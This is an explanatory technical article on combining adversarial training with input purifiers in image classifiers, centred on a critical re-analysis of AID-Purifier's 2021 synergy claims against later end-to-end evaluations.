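# Combining adversarial defences: adding input purifiers to adversarially trained image classifiers

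## Adversarial training, purification and how a combination is scored

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Since 2013 they have proposed many defences, most of which failed under closer testing. Adversarial training has held up best. Developers attack the training images during training and teach the classifier the true labels of the attacked versions. Purification instead leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a purifier, a step that alters every input before classification to remove an attack.

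A developer can use both defences by putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained model. The gains may add up or overlap, or the purifier may make the model worse at something it did well alone. The outcome of an experiment depends on the defences, how the experimenters attacked the combined system, and what they counted as a gain.

### Finding an adversarial example

Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, y its correct label and f the classifier. The attacker adds a perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε (epsilon), and succeeds if f(x + δ) differs from y. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images a system classifies correctly.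 Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated kind and size. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard, lists an undefended network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

To find δ, the attacker turns training on its head. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. One step of it reads

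xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction of change that raises the loss for each pixel. The attacker moves each pixel a small distance α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to within ε of its original value. A few dozen repetitions are usually enough. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

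PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. But when Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, the runs ended at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

### Adversarial training and its current records

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. With θ for the weights of the model, the objective of Mądry and colleagues is

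min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the images that the inner step has produced. If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no perturbation within ε can do harm, which is why the formula amounts to a security goal and not just to protection against one known attack. In practice the solution is imperfect. Their CIFAR-10 model stands on RobustBench at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy.

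Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would cause errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to avoid tuning an attack by hand for each new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that still gives a usable gradient when the model is extremely confident. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

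Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published models without random components. They found a lower robust accuracy than the published value for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The mixture of attacks was useful because a model could resist one attack and fail against another. A 2020 model by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under the first version of PGD but 0.00% under the second. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues scored only three points below its published value.

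AutoAttack is still the standard benchmark, and the best scores on it have risen a lot. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026. The CIFAR-10 track at ε = 8/255 held 98 robust models, none published after 2024, with an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The top model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.50% on the same images, almost six points above the top robust model and twelve above the average one.

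That leader, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), is already a combination of sorts. It adds a small operator before every activation function in an adversarially trained network that had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The operator replaces values close to a channel's average with the average, on the theory that such small variations carry little information about the picture but an attacker can exploit them. This raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The operator is an add-on, a defence attached to a finished base model whose weights stay fixed, but it sits inside the network rather than in front of it. Because it is flat around the average, it passes back no gradient there, and that alone can weaken the three of AutoAttack's four components that use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses none, so it guards against mistaking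 this effect for robustness, though probably not completely.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, tested a defence that is closer to purification. They put random noise and an edge-preserving smoothing filter in front of a network and adversarially trained the network with both in place. Its accuracy was 90.12% on clean images, 74.32% under AutoAttack and 73.00% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised systems. This is an easier setting than adding a purifier to a finished model, because the network adapted to the filter from the start of training.

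### Purifiers and stacks

If g is the purifier and f the base model, the two in series classify an image as f(g(x)). Such a series, treated as one system, is a stack. The purifier should change a clean image very little, so that g(x) ≈ x, and should bring an attacked image back near the original. Designers have mostly used generative models, which learn from clean pictures what a plausible picture looks like:

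- Defense-GAN replaces the input with a similar picture that a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained in competition with a second network that judges its output, is able to produce.
- PixelDefend uses a density model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and shifts pixel values within a narrow range towards more probable ones.
- Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure add random noise to the image, enough to drown the perturbation, and then remove the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model.

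The purifier g transforms each image rather than accepting or rejecting it, and the classifier f labels the result. An attacker needs one input x′ within ε of the original image x for which f(g(x′)) is wrong. The attacker does not have to defeat the two defences separately, so x′ need not fool f when f is used without g, or pass through g unchanged.

Without a purifier, the classifier f receives an image within ε of the original, the range covered by its adversarial training. With a purifier, f receives g(x′), where the attacker chooses x′. If g moves every image in that range closer to the original, the classifier's task becomes easier. But g is usually a large neural network with its own weaknesses, and a small, well-chosen change to its input may cause a larger change in its output. Suppose an attacker shifts a pixel by 8/255 and the purifier shifts it by a further 6/255 in the same direction.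 The classifier then receives a shift of 14/255, which is larger than any in its training. Adding a purifier can therefore make the system weaker than the base model alone. *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023) recounts that Gu and Rigazio found this problem in 2015 with a denoising network that removed perturbations well but could still leave the whole system more vulnerable.

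A purifier that never amplifies a perturbation can still let an attack through. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. A perfect version of that purifier would return such an image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it.

### Attacking the whole system

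An experimenter can test a stack in two ways. In a purifier-blind attack, the experimenter computes the perturbation on the base model alone and then feeds the result to the stack, as an attacker unaware of the purifier would. In an end-to-end attack, the experimenter computes the perturbation on the whole stack, f(g(x)), as an attacker with full knowledge of the system would. Purifiers tend to do well against purifier-blind attacks, because a perturbation tuned to one function often loses its effect when another function alters the image first.

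Even the purifier-blind test can overstate robustness. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a defence originally evaluated by running AutoAttack on the robust base model and passing the resulting images to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. The defended model scored 60.9% on them. When Croce and colleagues instead increased the loss on every image, whether or not the base model misclassified it, the defended model scored 52.2%, below the base model's own 53.9%.

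The end-to-end attack is the one that matters for security, but it is harder to carry out because PGD needs a gradient through the purifier. Some purifiers include steps, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient. Others run for so many iterations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, and many are random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the attack fail even though inputs that fool the classifier exist, so the defence looks stronger than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a form of it in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

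The same authors list results that should make a reader suspicious, such as a single-step attack beating one with many steps, or an attack without access to gradients beating one that has it. With an unlimited ε, the attacker can replace the whole picture, so any classifier's accuracy should fall to 0%, and the attack is at fault if it doesn't.

Two tools get around most masking. For a purifier without a usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, but on the way back, when computing the gradient, puts a simple stand-in in its place. As g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is a function that does nothing at all:

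∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x′ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x′)

BPDA purifies the current image, computes the base model's gradient at the purified version, and uses that gradient to update the unpurified image. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps, but over many steps the errors matter little. PixelDefend claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier behind the purifier, but BPDA reduced that to 9%.

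Attacking a random purifier calls for Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed this method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for physical objects, which are photographed from different angles and in different light. They optimised a surface pattern for its average effect over many random views, and printed a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a random purifier, the attacker averages over runs of the purifier instead of camera views. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can purify the same image several times, compute a gradient each time and follow the mean. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step when they attack randomised defences.

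Neither tool is exact, and the remaining error makes the defence look more robust than it is. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the true gradient through an entire diffusion purifier. They save the intermediate images on the way forward and recompute each step on the way back, whereas a naive attack would have to hold the calculations for all the steps in memory at once. DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, measured with an approximate gradient. Du and colleagues got 45.69% for a purifier of that type, and 42.75% when they averaged the system's answer over 50 purification runs so that the result did not depend on luck in a single run.

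For these reasons, a stack's score is rarely comparable with leaderboard scores. Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack was not designed for defences that run an optimisation on each input, and that RobustBench excludes both these and randomised defences. AutoAttack has a variant for randomised defences that includes EOT. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a different kind of randomised defence, so it cites leaderboard figures only as context.

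### Synergy, addition, redundancy and harm

To judge a pair of defences A and B, one needs four robust accuracies at the same ε: that of the undefended model, R(neither), those of the model with one defence, R(A) and R(B), and that of the model with both. The interaction score is

R(both) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

The score compares the pair's gain over the undefended model with the sum of the two separate gains. R(A) and R(B) each include the undefended model's performance, so the last term adds it back once to avoid subtracting it twice.

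In a hypothetical example, accuracy under attack is 5% for the undefended model, 50% with adversarial training alone and 15% with the purifier alone. The defences therefore gain 45 and 10 points over the undefended model, and adding both gains to its accuracy gives a predicted 5 + 45 + 10 = 60% for the combination.

| Robust accuracy of the pair | Interaction score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65 − 50 − 15 + 5 = +5 | Synergy: more than the sum of the gains |
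| 60% | 0 | Additive: exactly the sum |
| 55% | −5 | Partly redundant: less than the sum, but better than either part |
| 45% | −15 | Harmful: worse than the better part alone |

Authors often use "synergy" more loosely, for any pair of defences that beats both of its parts, as the 55% row does. In the strict sense, the defences must make each other more effective. The distinction matters for a claim like the one made in 2021 for AID-Purifier, an add-on for adversarially trained models, because a developer who already has the 50% model may want the extra five points regardless of the interaction score.

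A score above zero is a demanding standard. A pair that protects exactly the images that at least one of its defences protects alone cannot score above zero, because images that both defences protect count only once in the pair's total. For strict synergy, the pair has to protect images that neither defence protects alone.

The score is also limited because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If two defences reach 70% and 60% alone and the undefended model 0%, even a combination that reaches 100% would score −30, so a negative score for two strong defences is poor evidence that their effects overlap. Stalder and colleagues suspect that this limit affected their own results on a ten-class set of larger photographs, where noise and filter each worked well alone but the extra gain from combining them disappeared. They put the practical limit on accuracy nearer to 90%, since people misread some attacked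 images too. The limit is too far away to matter when a purifier that keeps 10% accuracy by itself is placed in front of a robust model at 75%.

Their main CIFAR-10 experiment used networks without adversarial training. Under a PGD-type attack at about 8/255, accuracy was 0.2% for the plain network, 1.0% with the filter alone, 25.5% with noise alone and 36.5% with both, for an interaction score of about +10. Under an attack that averaged over the noise, the figures were 0.2%, 1.2%, 12.0% and 18.9%, and the score fell to about +6. Some of the apparent synergy therefore came from a weakness in the first attack. The remaining +6 is still synergy in the strict sense, at least against the attacks they tried. The same calculation gives about +5 for clean accuracy, because each defence lowered accuracy on unattacked images, but the two together lowered it by less than the sum of their separate losses.

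Masking inflates the score when it affects the stack more than the parts. In the invented example, a pair might keep 65% accuracy under a purifier-blind attack but only 45% under an end-to-end attack, which would change the verdict from synergy to harm even though the defences are the same. Athalye and colleagues give a real example of a pair under a proper attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy and PixelDefend alone 9%, and the two together did no better than adversarial training alone. If the undefended model's robust accuracy is taken as zero, the interaction score is about −9, which means that the purifier's entire contribution was lost in the combination.

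## AID-Purifier: the 2021 experiment that reported synergy

In *AID-Purifier*, Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) reported gains from adding either PixelDefend or their own new purifier, AID-Purifier (AID for short), to adversarially trained networks. Three years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had found that PixelDefend added nothing to such a network. Hwang, Lee and Rhee wrote that AID "can also create synergies with adversarially-trained networks". Their tables give all four accuracies needed to calculate the interaction score for 24 pairs of a purifier and a robust base model, so readers can check the claim.

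Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) had already claimed in *PixelDefend* that adding their purifier to adversarial training gave "synergistic improvements". On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy under their strongest attack was 0% for an undefended network, 0% for one trained on single-step FGSM attacks, 46% for PixelDefend alone and 69% for PixelDefend with the FGSM-trained network. The interaction score is 69 − 0 − 46 + 0 = +23, a very large synergy in the strict sense. Their explanation was that purified images still carry some of the perturbation, which an adversarially trained network tolerates better than an ordinary one. This mechanism is plausible, but their attacks were purifier-blind. Athalye and colleagues later tested a similar pair with an end-to-end attack and found no benefit.

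### A detector of attacks, run in reverse

Defense-GAN and PixelDefend model what clean images look like. Hwang and colleagues instead trained an attack detector, then changed each image until the detector no longer flagged it. The detector is a small network, the discriminator D, which outputs the probability that an image contains an attack.

D receives the outputs of two layers of the base classifier rather than the image itself. These layers are the first convolution and the fifteenth residual block, near the end, and the classifier's weights stay fixed. A tiny input perturbation grows as it passes through a network, so the relation between an early and a late layer should differ between clean and attacked images. Before passing the outputs to D, AID averages each channel over the whole image, leaving a short list of numbers that a few fully connected layers can process.

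To train D, the researchers ran PGD against the base classifier to get a perturbation δ for each training image x. They labelled clean images 0 and attacked images 1, but they also filled in the range between the two with a technique called AVmixup. It stretches the perturbation by a factor γ (2 on one data set and 1.5 on the others), mixes the clean and the stretched image in a random proportion, and mixes the labels in the same proportion. With s drawn at random between 0 and 1, the training image and its target come to

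x̂ = x + s · γ · δ,  t = s

A detector trained only on clean images and full-strength attacks may give almost the same output for all images in between. D's output should instead reflect the strength of the attack, falling gradually along the path from the attacked image back to the clean one, because the next step needs that slope.

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) introduced AVmixup in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* to train the classifier itself, so their version mixes class labels. On CIFAR-10, the true class has full weight for the clean image but a weight of only 0.1 at the far end of the stretched perturbation, where the other nine classes share the rest. Hwang and colleagues kept the mixing but replaced the class labels with "clean" and "attacked".

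At test time the purifier moves each incoming image in small steps that lower D's output:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ D(xₙ)) )

This is PGD with the sign reversed and D in place of the loss. The projection Π keeps the result within a fixed range of the image the purifier receives. On CIFAR-10, the purifier takes ten steps of 2/255 within a range of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, it takes twenty steps within 16/255, which is twice the attacker's limit. It uses no class labels and treats attacked and clean images the same way.

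The researchers tested the ingredients of AID by removing them one at a time on a robust model for house numbers, which kept 38.17% accuracy under PGD without a purifier and 49.85% with the full version of AID. Without any mixing, AID still reached 46.02%, so a plain detector supplied about two thirds of the gain. Using one layer instead of two gave 48.93% at best. The choice of layers mattered more than their number, since three of the six pairs they tried did better than any single layer and the other three did worse than every single layer. Using two purification steps instead of ten gave 46.68%.

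AID is quick to train. On CIFAR-10 it took 15 minutes on one graphics card, against 1,056 minutes for PixelDefend, and it cleaned an image in 0.59 seconds, against 40.54. The comparison of cleaning times is somewhat favourable to AID, because Song and colleagues had reported 3.6 images per second for PixelDefend on the same data set, or about 0.28 seconds each, using a faster generation algorithm and a different card.

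### Four data sets, three base models and four attacks

Hwang and colleagues used four collections of small pictures: SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes) and TinyImageNet, the hardest of the four. The classifier was always a Wide-ResNet-34, a common large network in this field. They trained it in the ordinary way and in three robust ways, which they named after the first authors of the methods:

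- "Madry" is standard adversarial training with PGD.
- "Zhang" is TRADES, which adds a penalty when the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked version differ.
- "Lee" is adversarial training with AVmixup in its original role.

They attacked each classifier with four methods. PGD and MIM, a variant of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next, try to maximise the loss within a limit ε. DeepFool and C&W (after Carlini and Wagner) search for the smallest change that alters the label. The limit ε applies to the largest change to any pixel, and was 12/255 on SVHN and 8/255 on the other datasets. C&W instead measures the total size of the perturbation. It was not the most damaging attack on any system in the tables.

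The headline figure for each system is its "worst" accuracy, the lowest of the four. Athalye and colleagues recommend a stricter count, in which an image counts as correct only if the system classifies it correctly under every attack. The resulting accuracy can only be equal or lower, because PGD may fool some images and DeepFool others, and an attacker can try both on each image and keep whichever works.

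### Gains everywhere, synergy in fewer than half the pairs

The table gives these worst accuracies in per cent. The interaction scores are calculated from them, where R(neither) is the accuracy of the undefended network on the same data set.

| Data set | Classifier | No purifier | With AID | Score | With PixelDefend | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Undefended | 0.01 | 29.10 | | 23.34 | |
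| | Madry | 22.63 | 49.85 | −1.87 | 52.83 | +6.87 |
| | Zhang | 36.72 | 44.76 | −21.05 | 55.42 | −4.63 |
| | Lee | 46.17 | 62.70 | −12.56 | 64.14 | −5.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 0.00 | 1.35 | | 29.41 | |
| | Madry | 51.64 | 52.65 | −0.34 | 54.75 | −26.30 |
| | Zhang | 55.32 | 56.05 | −0.62 | 56.68 | −28.05 |
| | Lee | 46.44 | 49.13 | +1.34 | 51.83 | −24.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended | 0.02 | 1.72 | | 20.78 | |
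| | Madry | 25.42 | 27.71 | +0.59 | 27.34 | −18.84 |
| | Zhang | 28.51 | 30.58 | +0.37 | 30.61 | −18.66 |
| | Lee | 27.35 | 29.35 | +0.30 | 30.82 | −17.29 |
| TinyImageNet | Undefended | 0.00 | 0.61 | | 0.66 | |
| | Madry | 20.79 | 21.23 | −0.17 | 21.81 | +0.36 |
| | Zhang | 20.96 | 24.33 | +2.76 | 24.21 | +2.59 |
| | Lee | 26.91 | 30.97 | +3.45 | 29.81 | +2.24 |

Both purifiers raised the worst accuracy of every robust model on every data set. Hwang and colleagues' claim of synergy holds in all 24 cases in the loose sense, where a pair only has to beat each of its parts. It holds in ten cases in the strict sense, and only six of those ten scores exceed one point. The researchers report a single figure for each system, with no repeat runs, and on a test set of 10,000 images chance alone moves an accuracy near 50% by about half a point. Most of the pairs are therefore additive at best.

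The gains also vary widely by data set. The purifiers added between 8 and 30 points on SVHN, but between 0.4 and 5.4 on the other three data sets. On CIFAR-10, adding AID to the Madry model gains one point, and adding PixelDefend gains three.

PixelDefend's scores on the two CIFAR sets show how much of a purifier's benefit can be redundant when the model is already robust. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend alone raises an undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 29.41%. The Madry model misclassifies 48.36% of images under attack. If PixelDefend corrected 29.41% of those errors too, the combined defence would reach 65.9%, but it reached only 54.75%. Most of the images PixelDefend can correct are apparently ones that the adversarially trained model already classifies correctly.

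AID's scores near zero mean something different. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, AID alone kept less than 2% accuracy, so the score is less than 2 points below the gain. A score of +0.59 there is technically strict synergy, but a small one, in which AID hardly works alone and adds 2.29 points to a robust model.

The "worst" attack can also differ between the four terms of the formula. The largest score in the table, +6.87 for PixelDefend and the Madry model on SVHN, uses accuracy under MIM for each defence alone but accuracy under PGD for the pair. Using MIM for all four terms gives +9.84, which indicates strong synergy. Using PGD, a closely related attack, for all four gives −23.03, which indicates heavy redundancy. Under PGD, the Madry model alone keeps 38.17% accuracy and PixelDefend alone keeps 37.70%, and the pair's 52.83% is well below their sum.

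The TinyImageNet scores for the Zhang model have the same problem. DeepFool, which purifiers undo easily, was the most damaging attack on that model without AID, but PGD was the most damaging once AID was added. The headline gain of 3.37 points therefore compares accuracy under two different attacks. Under PGD alone, AID raised the model's accuracy from 24.11% to 24.33%, and the interaction score is −0.57. Four of the 24 pairs score above zero under PGD alone, and seven do under MIM alone.

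One sizeable result holds in every version of the calculation. On TinyImageNet with the Lee model, AID scores +3.45 on the worst figures, +3.33 under PGD and +2.71 under MIM. (The first score would be +3.84 if it used the model's true lowest accuracy, 26.52% under DeepFool, instead of the 26.91% in the "worst" column.) PixelDefend also stays clearly positive with this model. Each purifier was nearly useless alone but added three or four points to the robust network, roughly as the explanation of Song and colleagues predicts. This is the best evidence for synergy in the experiments, but it applies only when the attacker does not know about the purifier.

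### Two purifiers in a row

Hwang and colleagues also put PixelDefend and AID together in front of the same classifier. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 29.41% with PixelDefend alone, 1.35% with AID alone and 35.82% with both, giving an interaction score of +5.06. The scores on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were also positive, at just over one point each. On SVHN, the pair reached 42.67%, much better than either purifier alone but 9.76 points short of the sum of their separate gains.

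With a robust classifier, by contrast, the two purifiers' combined gain over the classifier alone fell short of the sum of their separate gains in all twelve cases. The shortfall was small on CIFAR-10, where the Madry model went from 54.75% with PixelDefend to 55.07% with both, and as large as 15.70 points on SVHN. The pair still beat the better single purifier in ten of the twelve cases. The two exceptions were on TinyImageNet, where the pair tied with PixelDefend for the Madry model and did worse than AID alone for the Lee model, at 30.56% against 30.97%.

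The third purifier in these experiments was NRP (Neural Representation Purifier), a network trained in the manner of a GAN to turn attacked images into clean ones. Hwang and colleagues describe its results as similar to PixelDefend's, and in many rows they are. The exception is the Madry model on CIFAR-10. NRP lowered its robust accuracy from 51.64% to 44.02%, and adding AID brought it back only to 46.27%. By the definitions used for the interaction score this is plain harm, and it happened under an attack that did not even take the purifier into account. The figure is a little odd, since the same stack kept 54.96% under MIM, while for the Zhang and Lee models with NRP the two attacks gave results within two points of each other. But the same gap appears again once AID is added, so a misprint seems unlikely. (Defense-GAN did far more damage to robust models on this data set.)

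Adding AID to NRP did not reliably improve robust accuracy. On SVHN, it lowered the Zhang model's robust accuracy from 50.63% to 50.27% and the Lee model's from 62.68% to 61.97%. Across the robust models, the two purifiers together beat the better one alone in six of eleven cases. The twelfth case, the Zhang model on CIFAR-100, is unusable because the published row repeats the figures for TinyImageNet.

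The largest strict synergy is between NRP and AID on the undefended CIFAR-10 network under the MIM attack. Accuracy was 6.60% with NRP alone, 1.35% with AID alone and 20.46% with both, a score of +12.51. This result also depends on the attack. Under PGD, NRP alone kept 41.02% and the pair kept 40.58%, so adding AID made accuracy slightly worse. The score for PixelDefend and AID likewise falls from +5.06 under MIM to −0.75 under PGD.

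### Diversity as the explanation

Hwang and colleagues attribute the success of combining PixelDefend and AID to "the diversity between the two purifiers". PixelDefend moves an image towards regions of high data density, where pictures resemble the training set. AID only adjusts the image to make its discriminator more likely to classify it as unattacked. This may move the image into a region that contains no natural pictures, so the researchers call AID "more adventurous". They argue that two purifiers with such different aims should repair different damage.

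The paper describes the aims accurately, since AID's procedure makes no use of how probable an image is. The idea that different aims lead to better joint protection is a conjecture that none of the paper's experiments test.

This would not have been hard to test. Song and colleagues had computed each image's probability under their density model, before and after purification, and ranked it among the training images. Attacked images ranked far too low, but after PixelDefend the images made with DeepFool or C&W were barely distinguishable from ordinary ones. The same measurement on AID's output would have shown whether it really leaves the dense regions. Comparing which images each purifier rescues would have shown whether they repair different damage. Running one purifier twice would also have helped, because a pair of purifiers can move an image further than either can alone, and the extra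 distance might explain the gain without any diversity. On SVHN with the Madry model, doubling AID's steps from ten to twenty did raise accuracy under PGD slightly, from 49.85% to 50.62%.

Some of the published figures count against the conjecture. If the two purifiers repaired different damage, their gains ought to add up in front of a robust classifier at least some of the time, and they never do. The DeepFool results also count against it. DeepFool reduces the Madry model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54.81%. AID raises it to 72.00%, PixelDefend to 72.71% and NRP to 70.69%. These results are within about two points of each other, although the three purifiers work on quite different principles. A likely reason is that DeepFool stops as soon as it has pushed the image just across the boundary between two classes, so almost any disturbance will push it back.

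The undefended CIFAR-10 network shows this more clearly. With AID in front, its accuracy was 79.55% under DeepFool and 78.36% under C&W, but only 2.15% under PGD and 1.35% under MIM, which push an image as far into the wrong class as they can. AID can reverse a perturbation that only just causes a misclassification, but can do almost nothing about a strong one. AID may help robust networks a little more because even PGD cannot push an image very far into the wrong class there. That would be a kind of synergy between the two defences, but one unrelated to regions outside the data.

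Hwang and colleagues also tried training AID's discriminator on several kinds of attack at once, but this did not help either. With PGD examples only, accuracy under PGD on SVHN was 37.25%. Adding C&W examples cut it to 8.51%, and adding DeepFool examples cut it to 1.16%. (The paper labels this as an experiment on the Madry model, but the first row of results matches the undefended network.) A purifier this sensitive to its training attack is a poor candidate for protecting against new attacks.

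### Warning signs in the paper's own figures

The main attacks did not account for the purifier, so the tables measure protection only against an attacker who does not know about it. AID-Purifier changes pixels by as much as the attacker did, or more, so it would probably spoil at least some perturbations tuned to the classifier alone.

In an appendix experiment, the researchers tested perturbations tuned to neither the purifier nor the classifier. They attacked a separate network, a VGG19, and fed the resulting SVHN images to their own models. AID raised the Madry model's accuracy from 62.52% to 80.74%, but lowered the Zhang model's from 85.14% to 80.71% and the Lee model's very slightly, from 79.94% to 79.69%. In the main table, AID had improved the Zhang and Lee models by 8 and 16.5 points. So for two of the three robust models, AID helped only when the attack targeted the classifier behind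 it. This is what one would expect if AID mostly works by disturbing finely tuned perturbations.

The Madry model for SVHN, which produced the most impressive gains, has problems of its own. The researchers attacked it with PGD at several sizes of ε:

| ε | Madry model | Madry model with AID | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 57.29% | 88.20% | +30.91 |
| 2/255 | 49.49% | 86.92% | +37.43 |
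| 4/255 | 42.18% | 83.82% | +41.64 |
| 8/255 | 34.94% | 73.14% | +38.20 |
| 12/255 | 38.17% | 49.85% | +11.68 |
| 16/255 | 22.28% | 28.62% | +6.34 |
| 32/255 | 1.27% | 1.59% | +0.32 |

The accuracy of the model without a purifier rises from 34.94% at 8/255 to 38.17% at 12/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because an attacker with the larger limit can reuse any perturbation allowed under the smaller one. Athalye and colleagues list an attack's failure to succeed more often at a larger ε as a sign of gradient masking. At 12/255, PGD must have missed at least 3.23% of the images, and probably many more, since MIM brought the same model down to 22.63% at the same ε. Running PGD for 200 steps instead of 40 lowered the measured accuracy from 38.17% to 34.86%, so the original attack had also stopped too early.

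The model also looks badly trained. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller network on SVHN with ordinary PGD training and measured 58.22% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The Madry model here scored 34.94% under a 40-step attack of the same size. The set-ups are not identical, but a 23-point gap is hard to explain by small differences between them. Perturbations of only 1/255 already reduced the model's accuracy to 57.29%. AID even made this model more accurate on unattacked images, which suggests that it was repairing a defect in the classifier as well as removing attacks. The gains of 27 and 30 points on SVHN are therefore weak evidence of what a purifier would add to a well-trained robust model. The results on the other three data sets, mostly gains of between one and four points, are a better guide.

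Hwang and colleagues did try one attack that takes the discriminator into account. It looks for an image that maximises

L_C − λ · L_D

where L_C is the classifier's loss, L_D is the discriminator's loss, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker wants an image that fools the classifier and looks clean to the discriminator, so that the purifier finds little to correct. The purifier improved accuracy in every case they tested, and they concluded that AID withstands an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

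The attack does not support so strong a conclusion. Its formula evaluates both losses at the image before purification and leaves out the ten or twenty purification steps. It also searches for images that both fool the bare classifier and look clean, although an attacker only needs the answer after purification to be wrong, so it will miss many images that would have worked. Croce and colleagues, who re-evaluated AID in 2022 with attacks on the whole stack, point out that this supposedly stronger attack did no more damage than attacks that ignored the purifier.

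## The same stack attacked as one system

In 2022 Croce and colleagues re-tested AID-Purifier and eight other published defences that run an iterative procedure on each image at test time. Seven alter the input before classification, and two work inside the network. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and four lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 tests, five of the nine were added to an adversarially trained model, and none of them made that model more robust.

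### AID-Purifier under an end-to-end attack

Croce and colleagues used the Madry models because Hwang and colleagues had published the matching discriminators. They tested the base models with AutoAttack. They then attacked the stack end to end with APGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, using BPDA to get a gradient past the purification steps. The figures come from 1,000 test images per data set.

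| Data set | ε | Base model | Stack, purifier-blind attack | Stack, end-to-end attack | Change from base, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% | −5.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% | −5.1 |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% | +18.6 |

On CIFAR-10, AID raises accuracy by 6.7 points against an attacker who doesn't know about it but lowers it by 5.5 points against one who does. The same reversal happens on CIFAR-100. With 1,000 images, the sampling error for an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain two drops of more than five points. Both pairs are harmful as defined for the interaction score, which is at most about −5.5 on CIFAR-10 and −5.1 on CIFAR-100, even if AID alone keeps no accuracy under an end-to-end attack.

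The sign of AID's effect flips because the two attackers optimise against different systems. A purifier-blind attacker tunes each pixel to the base model, and AID then moves the pixels in directions the attacker did not plan for. An end-to-end attacker can plan for these changes because AID has no random component, so it always corrects the same image in the same way.

The discriminator is probably easy to fool too. Hwang and colleagues trained it in a single pass over the data, using perturbations computed against the classifier. The training did not include images designed to mislead the discriminator itself.

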